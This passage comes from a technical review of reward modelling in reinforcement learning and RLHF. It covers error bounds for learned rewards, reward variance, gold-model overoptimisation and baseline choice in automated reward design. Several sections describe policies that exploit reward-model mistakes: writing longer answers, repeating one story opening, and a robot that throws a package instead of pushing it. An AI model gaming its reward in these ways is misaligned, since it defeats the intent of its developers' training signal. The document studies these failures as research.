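where min D(s, a) is the probability of the rarest pair. The second result fixes the error first. Suppose that some policy has a regret of at least L, and that the pairs it visits make up less than ε of the data. Then D is unsafe.

To prove this, one copies the reference and raises the reward to its maximum on every pair that the bad policy visits. These pairs are so rare in the data that the error stays below ε. But the bad policy now collects the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal under the learned reward.

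For example, an agent in an environment with a single state chooses among three actions.

| Action | Reference reward | Share of the data | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 39.5% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5% | 1.2 |

The learned reward is exact on 99.5% of the data, and its error is 0.005 × 1.2 = 0.006. Its preference accuracy would be 98% on pairs of different actions drawn from the data. But the optimal policy for it always takes action 3, the worst one, and has a regret of 1. An error below 0.005 would rule this out. The formula is stricter and requires an error below about 0.0018 to keep regret under one half.

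In larger tasks the requirement becomes practically impossible to meet. With a million state-action pairs, the rarest has a probability of at most one in a million, so the formula allows an error of at most 0.0000007. A better proof could raise this limit by at most a factor of √2.

In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to help build a bomb. People can phrase a harmful answer in countless languages and styles, some of which will rarely appear in the training data. A learned reward that wrongly favours one of these rare styles can still have a very low error. If harmful answers come in 100 styles that don't overlap, at least one style must make up 1% of the data or less, whatever data the developers collect. No data distribution is therefore safe if the allowed error is 1%.

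### What a penalty for leaving the starting policy can repair

Developers of language models usually limit how far training can move the policy. They subtract a penalty λ · KL(π‖π₀) from the reward, where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the new policy π differs from the starting policy π₀. When the agent makes a single choice, the best policy under this penalty has a simple form:

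π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(R̂(a)/λ)

Suppose the starting policy in the example takes the three actions as often as they appear in the data, and λ is 0.1. The new policy then takes action 3 about 5% of the time. Without the penalty, it would always take action 3. So the penalty can limit the effect of a modest overestimate of a rare action.

A larger overestimate overcomes the penalty. If the learned reward for action 3 is 2, the policy takes that action 99.4% of the time, yet the error rises only to 0.01. Making the action rarer doesn't prevent this. If it were a thousand times rarer, a learned reward of 2.7 would have the same effect, with an error of about 0.000013. The overestimate needed to overcome the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the action's rarity, while its contribution to the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the action's probability.

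Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training language models on a reward fitted to human preferences. The data is unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. This probably holds for most language models, because they concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of all possible answers. If the error is low enough, the penalised policy is guaranteed to be better than the starting policy, unless the starting policy was already the best choice under the penalty, but the required error may again be too small to reach.

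These results concern the worst case. A single bad reward function can make a data distribution unsafe, even if no real training procedure would ever produce that function. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory suggests, and that nobody has established how many practical failures come from unsafe data distributions.

These theorems also assume that the agent finds an optimal policy, which real training rarely does. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient methods, which repeatedly make answers with above-average rewards more likely. If a learned reward is wrong only about answers the starting policy hardly ever gives, then for a limited training time a policy trained on it stays close to one trained on the reference. This is because an answer's influence on each update is proportional to its current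 probability, so a rare answer starts with almost no influence.

This helps explain why short training runs often go well with imperfect rewards. But it is a weak guarantee, because the permitted probability of the wrongly scored answers falls exponentially with training time. With some convenient constants, the two policies stay within 1% of each other if that probability is at most about one in a million for one unit of time, or about four in 100 billion for two. The proof also assumes exact gradients and a single prompt.

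### Similar weights can produce different behaviour

In research on robots that learn from people, the reward is often a weighted sum of features, R = w · φ(τ), where φ(τ) lists measurements of a trajectory such as its length and smoothness. The natural check is to compare the learned weights with the true ones. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, examined the most common version of this check, alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. They compared it with relative reward, the reward of the trajectory that is best under the learned weights divided by the best possible reward, both under the user's weights. (If rewards are negative, they invert the ratio.)

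Their first example is a robot that drives at constant speed along Dubins paths, which are made of arcs and straight lines. The two features are path length and jerkiness, both negated so that less is better. A user weights them equally, and two estimates of the weights are off by the same amount in opposite directions.

| Weights for length and jerkiness | Alignment | Reward, first goal | Reward, second goal |
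|---|---|---|---|
| User: 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | −5.84 | −3.39 |
| Estimate A: 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| Estimate B: 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | −6.36 | −3.39 |

The two estimates have the same alignment score. On the way to the first goal, the user loses 0.52 with estimate B and only 0.08 with estimate A. For the second goal, only B gives the best possible path. A researcher who had scored trajectories only for the first goal would have picked A, which is the wrong estimate for the second.

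Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that both problems can be arbitrarily bad. At any alignment below 1, there is no limit on how much reward the robot can lose. Suppose the estimate is (0.49, 0.51), an alignment of 0.9998, and one path scores 1,000 lower than another on the first feature and 970 higher on the second. This path is worse by 15 under the user's weights but better by 4.7 under the estimate, so the robot takes it. Multiplying both differences by 1,000 raises the loss to 15,000 and leaves the alignment unchanged. The second theorem states that a relative reward close to 1 in a training task does not guarantee a relative reward above 0 in a test task.

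The first theorem depends partly on the units used for the features, since the features can be any size. Alignment also ignores how much each feature varies between trajectories, which a correlation between rewards, as in EPIC, would take into account. The experiments are more informative. They cover three planning problems: the Dubins robot with a third feature for distance from people, a driving simulation, and a robot arm that serves drinks. For each problem, Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew 100 random weight vectors and treated each as an estimate of a user's weights. They repeated this with 40 random seeds.

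| Problem | Features | Mean correlation of alignment with relative reward | Mean correlation of relative reward in training and test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins robot | 3 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Driving | 4 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Serving drinks | 8 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Individual results vary widely around the averages. In the driving problem, the correlation between alignment and relative reward ranged from −0.39 to 0.96 for individual users and tasks. This is partly because behaviour changes abruptly as the reward weights vary. A planner may keep a robot on one side of an obstacle for a wide range of weights, then switch sides after a tiny change.

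These experiments used random vectors, not estimates from a learning algorithm. A learning algorithm's estimates would cluster near the user's weights, where the correlation could be higher or lower than among random vectors. The results still give good reason not to report alignment alone, but they don't show how often published comparisons have picked the wrong method.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

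A policy trained on a reward that ranks every answer correctly can still do badly within a limited training budget. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, where reward variance is the variance of the learned reward over the answers the current policy gives to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled answers.

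In the simplest kind of policy, each answer y has its own adjustable score, and a higher score makes the answer more likely. Without a KL penalty, policy gradient changes the score at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, these rates are all close to zero and the policy barely changes. Preference accuracy cannot detect this because it depends only on the order of the rewards. Multiplying the rewards by a constant may not solve the problem, because most of the reward's range may lie between answers that the policy almost never gives, with the likely answers bunched together in the middle.

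Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. They also show that training on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training on one that orders almost every pair wrongly, if the inaccurate reward scores a single good answer far above the rest.

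They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. The reference was ArmoRM, a published reward model. They trained five reward models on its labels, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between the reference's rewards while keeping the rewards in the same order. They then put all the rewards on a common scale and trained policies on each for six epochs, or passes through the prompts, with three runs per reward.

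| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Compressed reference | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Reference | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

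Training on the compressed reference raised the reference reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward even worked better than training on the reference itself, which has a lower variance than any of the five trained models. This advantage disappeared with longer training. Policies trained on a learned reward stopped improving on the reference reward sooner, and some may get worse, because they increasingly exploit the learned reward's mistakes. A normalised return could therefore be above 1 after two epochs and later fall below it.

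After one epoch, the increase in reference reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

These correlations rest on six reward models, and the compressed reference strongly affects them. The five trained models rank the same by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so comparing them cannot separate the two explanations. The case for variance comes from the theory and the compressed reference's poor result, which together are fairly convincing. But this evidence doesn't make high variance a goal in itself. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and the gains did not carry over to the reference.

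The second experiment also showed that the best reward model depends on the language model being trained. The single ranking of reward models that most benchmarks publish therefore cannot be right for every language model. The best choice also depends on how the reward is used. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the one with the highest reward is kept. Only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward is the best choice whatever its variance.

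Some errors can even speed up training. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer worth 0.6 30% of the time, the best answer, worth 1, 1% of the time, and answers worth 0 the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.19. By the formula above, the mediocre answer's score rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.123, and the best answer's at only 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.008. If the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, only the best answer's score rises. Shang and colleagues prove that without such an error, policy gradient can stay near a mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. They designed versions of preference accuracy that weight mistakes by their likely harm to training. These usually correlated better with RLHF results than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

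*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar experience with larger models. It trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each in the same RLHF procedure. Scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, were a useful guide overall, but a higher score did not always lead to better chat answers. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With the smallest reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers.

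### Gold reward models and overoptimisation

Language models have no equivalent of a simulator's hand-written reward, and having people judge every checkpoint is expensive. Researchers therefore often use another reward model as the reference, as Razin and colleagues did with ArmoRM. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call such a reference a gold model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The gold model acts as the simulated teacher, providing the labels used to fit the learned reward, or proxy, and later scores the policy.

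Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. They then optimised against each proxy with reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score, and later it fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

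- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

with constants α and β that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance.

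Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, which is the situation in the theorems of Fluri and colleagues. Independent, normally distributed noise would not explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus such noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores would improve the gold score less than expected, but would never lower it. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given distance from the initial policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

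*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the method to algorithms that train a policy directly on preferences. It reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) still follows the original design, using 500 held-out prompts and a public 13-billion-parameter model to provide the gold score.

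In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026) applied it to creative writing, using reward models that judge by writing text. The 32-billion-parameter gold model learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes. Smaller judges learned from the gold model's choices. Some wrote out their reasoning before a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. Each judge then trained a policy by repeatedly comparing two new stories the policy had written. Raychev and colleagues rated the policies' checkpoints with Elo scores, as used in chess. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

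One run used a policy and a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters each. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from the gold model fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are separate, so only the changes are comparable. By the judge's ratings, the later checkpoint would beat the earlier one 72% of the time, compared with 15% by the gold model's ratings.

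This is a clear case of overoptimisation relative to the gold model, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The fall is measured in a single run, starting from that run's highest gold rating, which was probably partly due to luck. Ratings also moved a lot between neighbouring checkpoints, and the gold rating was still 577 ten steps before the end.

In the wider comparison, a judge's accuracy did not reliably predict how good a policy it trained. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than judges that gave only verdicts. Yet the verdict-only judges trained policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their average advantage across all eight was 126 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in five. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be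 the cause. Among successive versions of one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

None of these scores is a human judgement. Gao and colleagues distinguish the gap between the learned reward and the labels from the gap between the labels and what people want. An experiment with a gold model can measure only the first gap. If voters on Reddit prefer stories for reasons that have little to do with quality, the gold model may learn the same preference, and a policy that satisfies it will get a high score.

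The gold model is also a learned reward and can make mistakes. Raychev and colleagues measured 79% agreement between their gold model and the Reddit votes on human-written stories. As training makes the policy's stories less like human ones, that figure becomes a weaker guide to the gold model's reliability. A rise or fall in the gold score might then reflect the gold model's mistakes. Mistakes that it shares with the proxy are harder to notice, because a policy that exploits them improves on both scores. The risk of shared mistakes is considerable here, since all the models belong to the Qwen3 family and the smaller judges were trained on the gold model's labels.

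Raychev and colleagues found signs of both problems. When a different model compared the best checkpoints from the two kinds of judge, those from the verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold rating began with the same line. A judge that compares one pair of stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, which a person would notice after reading ten.

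## Dense reward or success signal as the baseline

In several of the experiments so far, policies trained on a learned reward outscored policies trained on the reference. Researchers often call this beating the ground truth, but its meaning depends on the reference, which may have been a success signal that gave the training algorithm almost nothing to learn from, or a dense shaped reward with flaws of its own.

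### What a win over the reference can mean

If researchers score policies with the reference reward, a policy trained on another reward can score higher than one trained on the reference only if training on the reference did not find the best policy. The higher score shows that the other reward was easier to learn from, not that it describes the task better.

Much the same applies when the baseline is a success signal and the score is the success rate, because a policy that maximises one usually maximises the other. An exception is that discounting can favour a quick attempt over a slower one that is more likely to succeed. Suppose a robot arm that moves at random puts a cup on a shelf once in 10,000 attempts. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 61% chance of never succeeding, in which case every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing. A learned reward that increases as the cup moves towards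 the shelf would easily beat this baseline, even if it were wrong about much else.

A dense baseline can also lose because its optimal policy may be bad at the task. Suppose the arm gets 0.1 for every step in which it touches the cup and 5 for placing it, which ends the episode. With no time limit and a discount factor of 0.99, holding the cup forever has a discounted return of 10 from any step, twice the reward for placing it. The optimal policy therefore never places the cup, and almost any sensible learned reward would lead to a higher success rate.

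Longer training helps tell the two explanations apart. If the learned reward was only easier to learn from, the baseline policy should gradually catch up. If the dense reward encourages the wrong behaviour, the gap will probably persist or grow.

### Ant and Bouncing Balls

The Ant task of Christiano and colleagues, in which a four-legged robot has to walk, is an early example of a dense reference reward that was hard to learn from. Training with human preferences between clips led to a higher reference return than training with preferences computed from the reference. People had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be useful reward shaping. The reference already included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

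People's answers won by making the same goal easier to reach, not by expressing a better goal, since the score was the reference return. The win was partly due to the instructions the researchers wrote, and a better upright bonus might have helped the reference reward as much. The human result also came from a single run.

Wulfe and colleagues provide a cleaner example in Bouncing Balls, because they knew exactly how their rewards differed. The reference rewards the agent only when it is close to its goal. They made an equivalent reward by adding potential shaping based on the square root of the distance to the goal, then trained policies on both rewards and on two learned ones. The table shows returns under the reference, averaged over five runs. Its last two columns divide these returns by the return of each possible baseline.

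| Reward used for training | DARD distance, random coverage | Return | Relative to reference | Relative to shaped reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 9.61 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Reference with potential shaping | 0 | 12.0 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 12.0 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 10.8 | 1.12 | 0.90 |

The shaped reference outperforms the reference by 25%, even though the distance between them is zero. The gap is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The preference reward also outperforms the reference, even though a program computed its training preferences from reference returns, so it contains no information about the task that the reference lacks. It falls 10% short of the shaped reference, which is a more informative comparison because that baseline was easier to train on.

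In Reacher, the reference reward already includes a penalty for distance from the target, and adding potential shaping did not improve results. The policy trained on the shaped version scored 78.4 (standard error 3.2), against 82.4 (standard error 1.1) for the plain reference. Training on the preference reward had beaten the reference in Bouncing Balls, but in Reacher it reached only 40% of the reference policy's return. Some of that difference must come from the tasks, but the baseline in Reacher was also harder to beat.

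When the reference reward is sparse, a potential-shaped copy of it is a useful extra baseline. If training on the shaped copy gives better results than training on the original, the improvement comes only from easier learning. A learned reward that beats the original but not the shaped copy has probably helped only by making learning easier.

### Returns under different rewards are not comparable

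Comparing a dense baseline with a sparse one requires a score that means the same thing for both, because removing a dense reward's extra terms changes the return even if the behaviour stays the same.

Scores can differ by nearly a factor of three depending on whether the reward is dense or sparse. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent read a simulator's source code and write a program to control the simulated craft or robot, once with a dense reward in the code and once with a sparse one. In Lunar Lander without wind, the resulting programs averaged 289.6 under the dense reward and 100 under the sparse one. The programs written for the sparse reward still landed almost every time, and Zhang, Cui and colleagues attribute their lower score mainly to the missing shaping terms.

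The results for battles in StarCraft II are win rates, which can be compared across the two rewards. In one battle of eight units against nine, the programs won 85% of the time with the dense reward and 56% with the sparse one, so the sparse reward probably led to worse play. However, each figure averages only three runs, and the dense runs varied widely. In the same battle, the win rate of QMIX, a reinforcement learning algorithm for teams of agents, fell from 95% with the dense reward to zero with the sparse one.

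Using the dense return to score every policy on one scale would favour those trained on that reward, since only they learned to collect its extra terms. In the cup example, it would even rank the arm that holds the cup above the arm that places it. A task metric such as success rate avoids both problems, provided it measures everything the designer cares about.

### Two baselines in automated reward design

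Researchers in automated reward design routinely use both kinds of baseline. In this field, a language model writes reward functions as computer code. The system trains a policy on each candidate and measures it with a task metric, and the model then uses the results to write better candidates. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, made this loop popular. Its baselines are a sparse reward based on the task metric, as a lower reference point, and the dense reward written by the benchmark's designers, as an upper one. Eureka's score for a new reward is

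normalised score = (method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

where each term is the task metric reached by a policy trained on that reward. A score of 0 means no better than the sparse reward, and 1 normally means as good as the human one. If the success rates are 0.45 for the method, 0.05 for the sparse reward and 0.25 for the human reward, the score is 0.40/0.20 = 2.0. If the human reward had reached 0.65, the same method with the same success rate would score 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. A score of 2.0 can therefore reflect a very good new reward or a mediocre human one.

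The formula also assumes that the human reward does better than the sparse one. Suppose the sparse reward reaches 0.6, the human reward 0.5 and the method 0.55. The score is −0.5, although the method beats the human reward. Without the absolute value, the score would be 0.5, but a method that reached only 0.4, worse than both baselines, would score 2. Neither version is reliable when the sparse reward does better than the human one.

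Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, organise candidate reward functions as a tree and use Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, to decide which one to develop next. They test on 17 tasks from IsaacGym and Bi-DexHands, two collections of simulated robots. They point out that a task metric could serve directly as the reward, but is often too sparse to train on. It can also be too sparse to guide the search, because the early candidates on hard tasks all score close to zero. They therefore also ask the language model how likely each candidate is to produce an expert-level policy.

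In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the language model three roles: proposing unusual rewards, cautiously refining the best one, and combining parts of good ones. They evaluate R2E on 14 tasks from the same two collections, with five random seeds, and also run Eureka, RF-Agent and REvolve (which evolves a population of reward functions) with the same language model. The table gives their results for the six IsaacGym tasks, each with its own metric. The last column is derived from the other three.

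| Task | Sparse | Human | R2E | Normalised score of R2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.00 | 6.33 | 7.26 | 1.18 |
| Anymal | −1.962 | −0.023 | −0.014 | 1.00 |
| Quadcopter | −0.345 | −0.091 | −0.021 | 1.27 |
| AllegroHand | 0.06 | 11.37 | 23.45 | 2.07 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 8.13 |
| ShadowHand | 0.05 | 6.94 | 8.96 | 1.29 |

R2E's average is 2.49, but FrankaCabinet, a robot arm task, accounts for more than half of the total. R2E's score on this task is so high because the human reward, the denominator, reached only 0.123. The 0.123 is also imprecise, since individual runs had a standard deviation of 0.089. If the human reward had reached 0.20, the same R2E policies would have scored 5.0 on this task and 1.97 on average.

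Anymal, a four-legged robot, has the opposite problem. Its metric is apparently a negative error with a maximum of zero. The sparse reward scored so far below zero that the human reward already closes 99% of the gap. R2E cut the remaining error by about 42%, but its normalised score is only 1.005, and a perfect policy would score 1.012.

Leaving out FrankaCabinet keeps the ranking of the four systems but makes them look much more alike.

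| System | Average, six tasks | Average without FrankaCabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve | 1.97 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

(Chang and colleagues report an average of 1.85 for REvolve, but their results for the six tasks average 1.97.) The gap between R2E and RF-Agent shrinks from 0.34 to 0.11. The improvement on FrankaCabinet is real, since policies went from rarely doing well to scoring 1.00 in every run. But an average of ratios gives this improvement more weight than the other five tasks combined. The median of R2E's six scores, 1.28, is a fairer summary, and the table of raw results is even better.

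### What the search adds to the comparison

R2E chooses the best of 80 candidate rewards by the same task metric that it reports. Retraining on the chosen reward with five seeds removes much of the luck, but the result still depends on the metric, as with tuning on a reference. The search also takes 80 training runs, while the human baseline is a single reward function that R2E does not improve for the training algorithm in use.

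The size of the search can decide who wins. Chang and colleagues varied the number of rounds on Ant, with 16 candidates in each.

| Candidates tried | Result on Ant | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.83 | 0.72 |
| 48 | 5.76 | 0.89 |
| 80 | 7.26 | 1.18 |
| 112 | 7.68 | 1.25 |

With 16 or 48 candidates, R2E does worse than the human reward, and with 80 it does better. The results support the claim that a long automated search can improve on the benchmark's original reward, but not that a language model designs better rewards than an expert would with the same metric and 80 training runs. For a fairer baseline, a person or a simple search over the coefficients would revise the human reward using the same number of training runs.

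The comparison with the sparse baseline is different because the sparse reward and the search have the same objective. On tasks where the metric is the success rate, the sparse baseline rewards success directly, while the search uses the success rate to select among dense rewards. The gain over the sparse baseline therefore measures how much easier the dense reward code made the task to learn, though the search required many extra training runs.

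### When success is not the whole task

A success signal can also leave out part of what the designer wants. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a humanoid robot that has to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. Eureka found a reward that led the robot to throw the package there. The benchmark's success check tests only whether the task goal is met, so it counts the throw as a success.

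RDA selects rewards by having a vision-language model watch videos of the trained policies and score each part of the task. The RDA paper compares the system with a sparse human baseline, a dense human baseline and Eureka, using three seeds on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. It reports success rates separately from an alignment rate, for which GPT-4.1, another vision-language model, rates how well the behaviour follows the written instructions.

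On the tabletop tasks, both RDA and Eureka clearly beat the human rewards. RDA had an alignment rate of 0.95 and a success rate of 0.90. On the humanoid tasks, the human rewards largely failed, and RDA matched Eureka on success but had a higher alignment rate. Success rates alone would have shown little difference between the two systems on the humanoid tasks.

The alignment result deserves some caution because RDA selects its rewards with GPT-5 and the final judge comes from the same company, so the two models may share preferences that people don't. HumanoidBench also has no written instructions, so Lee, Subramanian and colleagues wrote their own. But reporting two raw rates avoids the problem of small denominators, and a reader who cares only about the package's final position can ignore the second rate.

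### Sparse rewards that beat dense ones

Research on cyber defence contradicts the assumption that dense rewards train better policies, which underlies the use of the sparse reward as the lower baseline. In this research, an agent learns to protect a simulated computer network from an attacker. The usual dense reward combines many penalties and incentives for network states and for disruptive actions, such as taking a machine offline to repair it.

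In *Less is more?*, Hicks (2025) compared a typical dense reward with two sparse ones, using a separate ground-truth score to evaluate all three. The sparse rewards, especially the one given whenever the network was uncompromised, led to more effective defenders and more stable training. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (2026) extended the comparison to two simulators, networks of various sizes, and both policy gradient and value-based algorithms. Sparse rewards again did better and produced less risky policies, but only when they matched the goal and the agent encountered them often.

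The second condition explains much of the difference from robotics. If the network starts out uncompromised, a defender receives reward from the first step and learns from losing it. A robot arm with a success signal may go through thousands of attempts before its first reward. The label "sparse" is therefore a poor guide to how hard a baseline is to learn from. It would be more useful to report the share of early training episodes that contain any reward.

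The choice of ground-truth score affects the comparison as much as the choice of rewards. If the score measures only how well the network stays protected, it favours a reward function that rewards only protection, and a score that also penalised the defender's actions could narrow the gap. Still, the comparison would have been impossible without a common score, because the dense and sparse returns in these simulators measure different things. The results also mean that a new reward could beat the dense human baseline in such a simulator and still do worse than a simple sparse reward.

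### Does dense reward track final success?

A dense reward makes a better baseline if its terms come from the success condition itself. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, built such a reward for agents that carry out tasks on websites, such as placing an order. They generated 500 artificial sites, with a database behind each one, and broke every task into conditions that a program can check, such as visiting a required page or creating the right record. Progress, Ψ, is the weighted share of these conditions that hold. The reward for a step is

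r = success + 0.5 · (change in Ψ) − 0.2 · (rejected update) − 0.01

where success is 1 on completion and a rejected update is an attempt to change the database in an invalid way. Undoing a condition costs what satisfying it earned, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the same step. Episodes last at most 40 steps. If a task starts with no progress, completing it therefore earns at least 1.1 in total, before any rejected updates, while an unfinished attempt earns less than 0.5.

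They then tested whether progress predicts success in practice by comparing three measures of progress on attempts from partly trained policies. The first counted visible changes such as clicks and form edits, the second was a language model's judgement of the rendered pages, and the third was Ψ. For each measure they calculated, among other things, how often an attempt failed despite a final progress score above 0.8.

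Ψ tracked success best. Attempts with a progress score of 0.7 succeeded roughly 70% of the time, and the success rate rose almost steadily from the lowest tenth of progress scores to the highest. The count of visible changes greatly overestimated success, since an agent can click and type a great deal without achieving anything. The language model did better but overrated attempts in which the page looked right while a hidden database field was wrong.

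Some of this agreement is built in, because a task succeeds only if its conditions hold. The test also used policies that were still learning, and a policy trained for longer might find ways to raise progress without finishing the task. The more direct evidence comes from training the same small policy for a million steps on the same corrected sites, with and without the progress terms, and comparing the success rates.

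| Test tasks | Reward for success only | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| New artificial sites | 42.6% | 58.7% |
| WebArena (a subset) | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| WebShop | 37.2% | 43.8% |
| MiniWoB++ | 48.5% | 55.4% |

The last three rows are existing benchmarks with their own success checks, so the gain does not depend on the conditions that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues wrote. The 95% intervals over three seeds do not overlap on WebShop or MiniWoB++, but they do on WebArena. Since both rewards have the same goal, the dense one most likely did better because it was easier to learn from within a million steps. A longer run with the success signal might close part of the gap.

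Dense rewards helped less on the uncorrected sites, where broken links and missing buttons made many tasks impossible. An agent could still meet most of the conditions for an impossible task. Before using a dense reward as a baseline, researchers can check for this problem by counting the episodes in which an agent makes a lot of progress but fails.

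## How shaping weights change the verdict

A dense reference reward is usually a weighted sum, and someone chose the weights. The simplest case has only one:

R = success + w · extra

A reference reward may combine a success signal with an extra term weighted by w, such as a bonus for being near the goal or a penalty for effort. Changing w can change which policy is optimal, how easily an agent learns it, and how closely a learned reward appears to agree with the reference. A benchmark fixes w at a single value, so its ranking of learned rewards may hold only at that value.

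### When the optimal policy flips

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent is one step from the goal. It can finish now for a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or stay where it is for a bonus of w per step. Staying forever is worth

w + 0.99w + 0.99²w + … = w/(1 − 0.99) = 100w

so the agent should finish if w is below 0.01 and never finish if w is above it. Staying for a while and finishing later is no better than the best of these two. Each step of delay earns w and costs 0.01, because the success reward arrives one step later, so if one step of delay pays, so does the next. At w = 0.009 the optimal policy always succeeds, and at w = 0.011 it never does.

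The threshold is 1 − γ, so it depends on the discount factor, which researchers often treat as a setting of the algorithm. A bonus of 0.005 is harmless with γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.999 the threshold falls to 0.001, and the same bonus keeps the agent from ever finishing.

If the bonus is written as potential shaping, there is no threshold above which staying near the goal beats finishing. When the state near the goal has a potential of c and the terminal state has a potential of zero, finishing adds −c. Staying adds 0.99c − c = −0.01c per step, and the discounted sum over infinitely many steps is also −c. Finishing is therefore worth 1 − c and staying forever is worth −c, so finishing is better by 1 whether c is 0.01 or 1,000.

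This works only if the shaping term includes the discount factor. If a designer rewards the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), staying yields 0 and finishing yields 1 − c, so the agent stays forever if c is above 1.

### Collision penalties in driving rewards

Published reward functions have the same problem with more terms. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. At least 13 used shaping terms, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. For nine of the reward functions, the researchers could estimate the returns of two trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash the higher return.

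Whether a reward function ranks a crash above staying parked can depend on a single weight. Suppose a simplified reward function gives 1 for the progress made in a full trip, 0.5 for half a trip and 0 for staying parked, and subtracts k for a collision. A car that crashes halfway gets 0.5 − k, which is more than it would get for staying parked if k is below 0.5.

Getting this order right is not enough, because k also determines how much risk is worth taking. Knox and colleagues look for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

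G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

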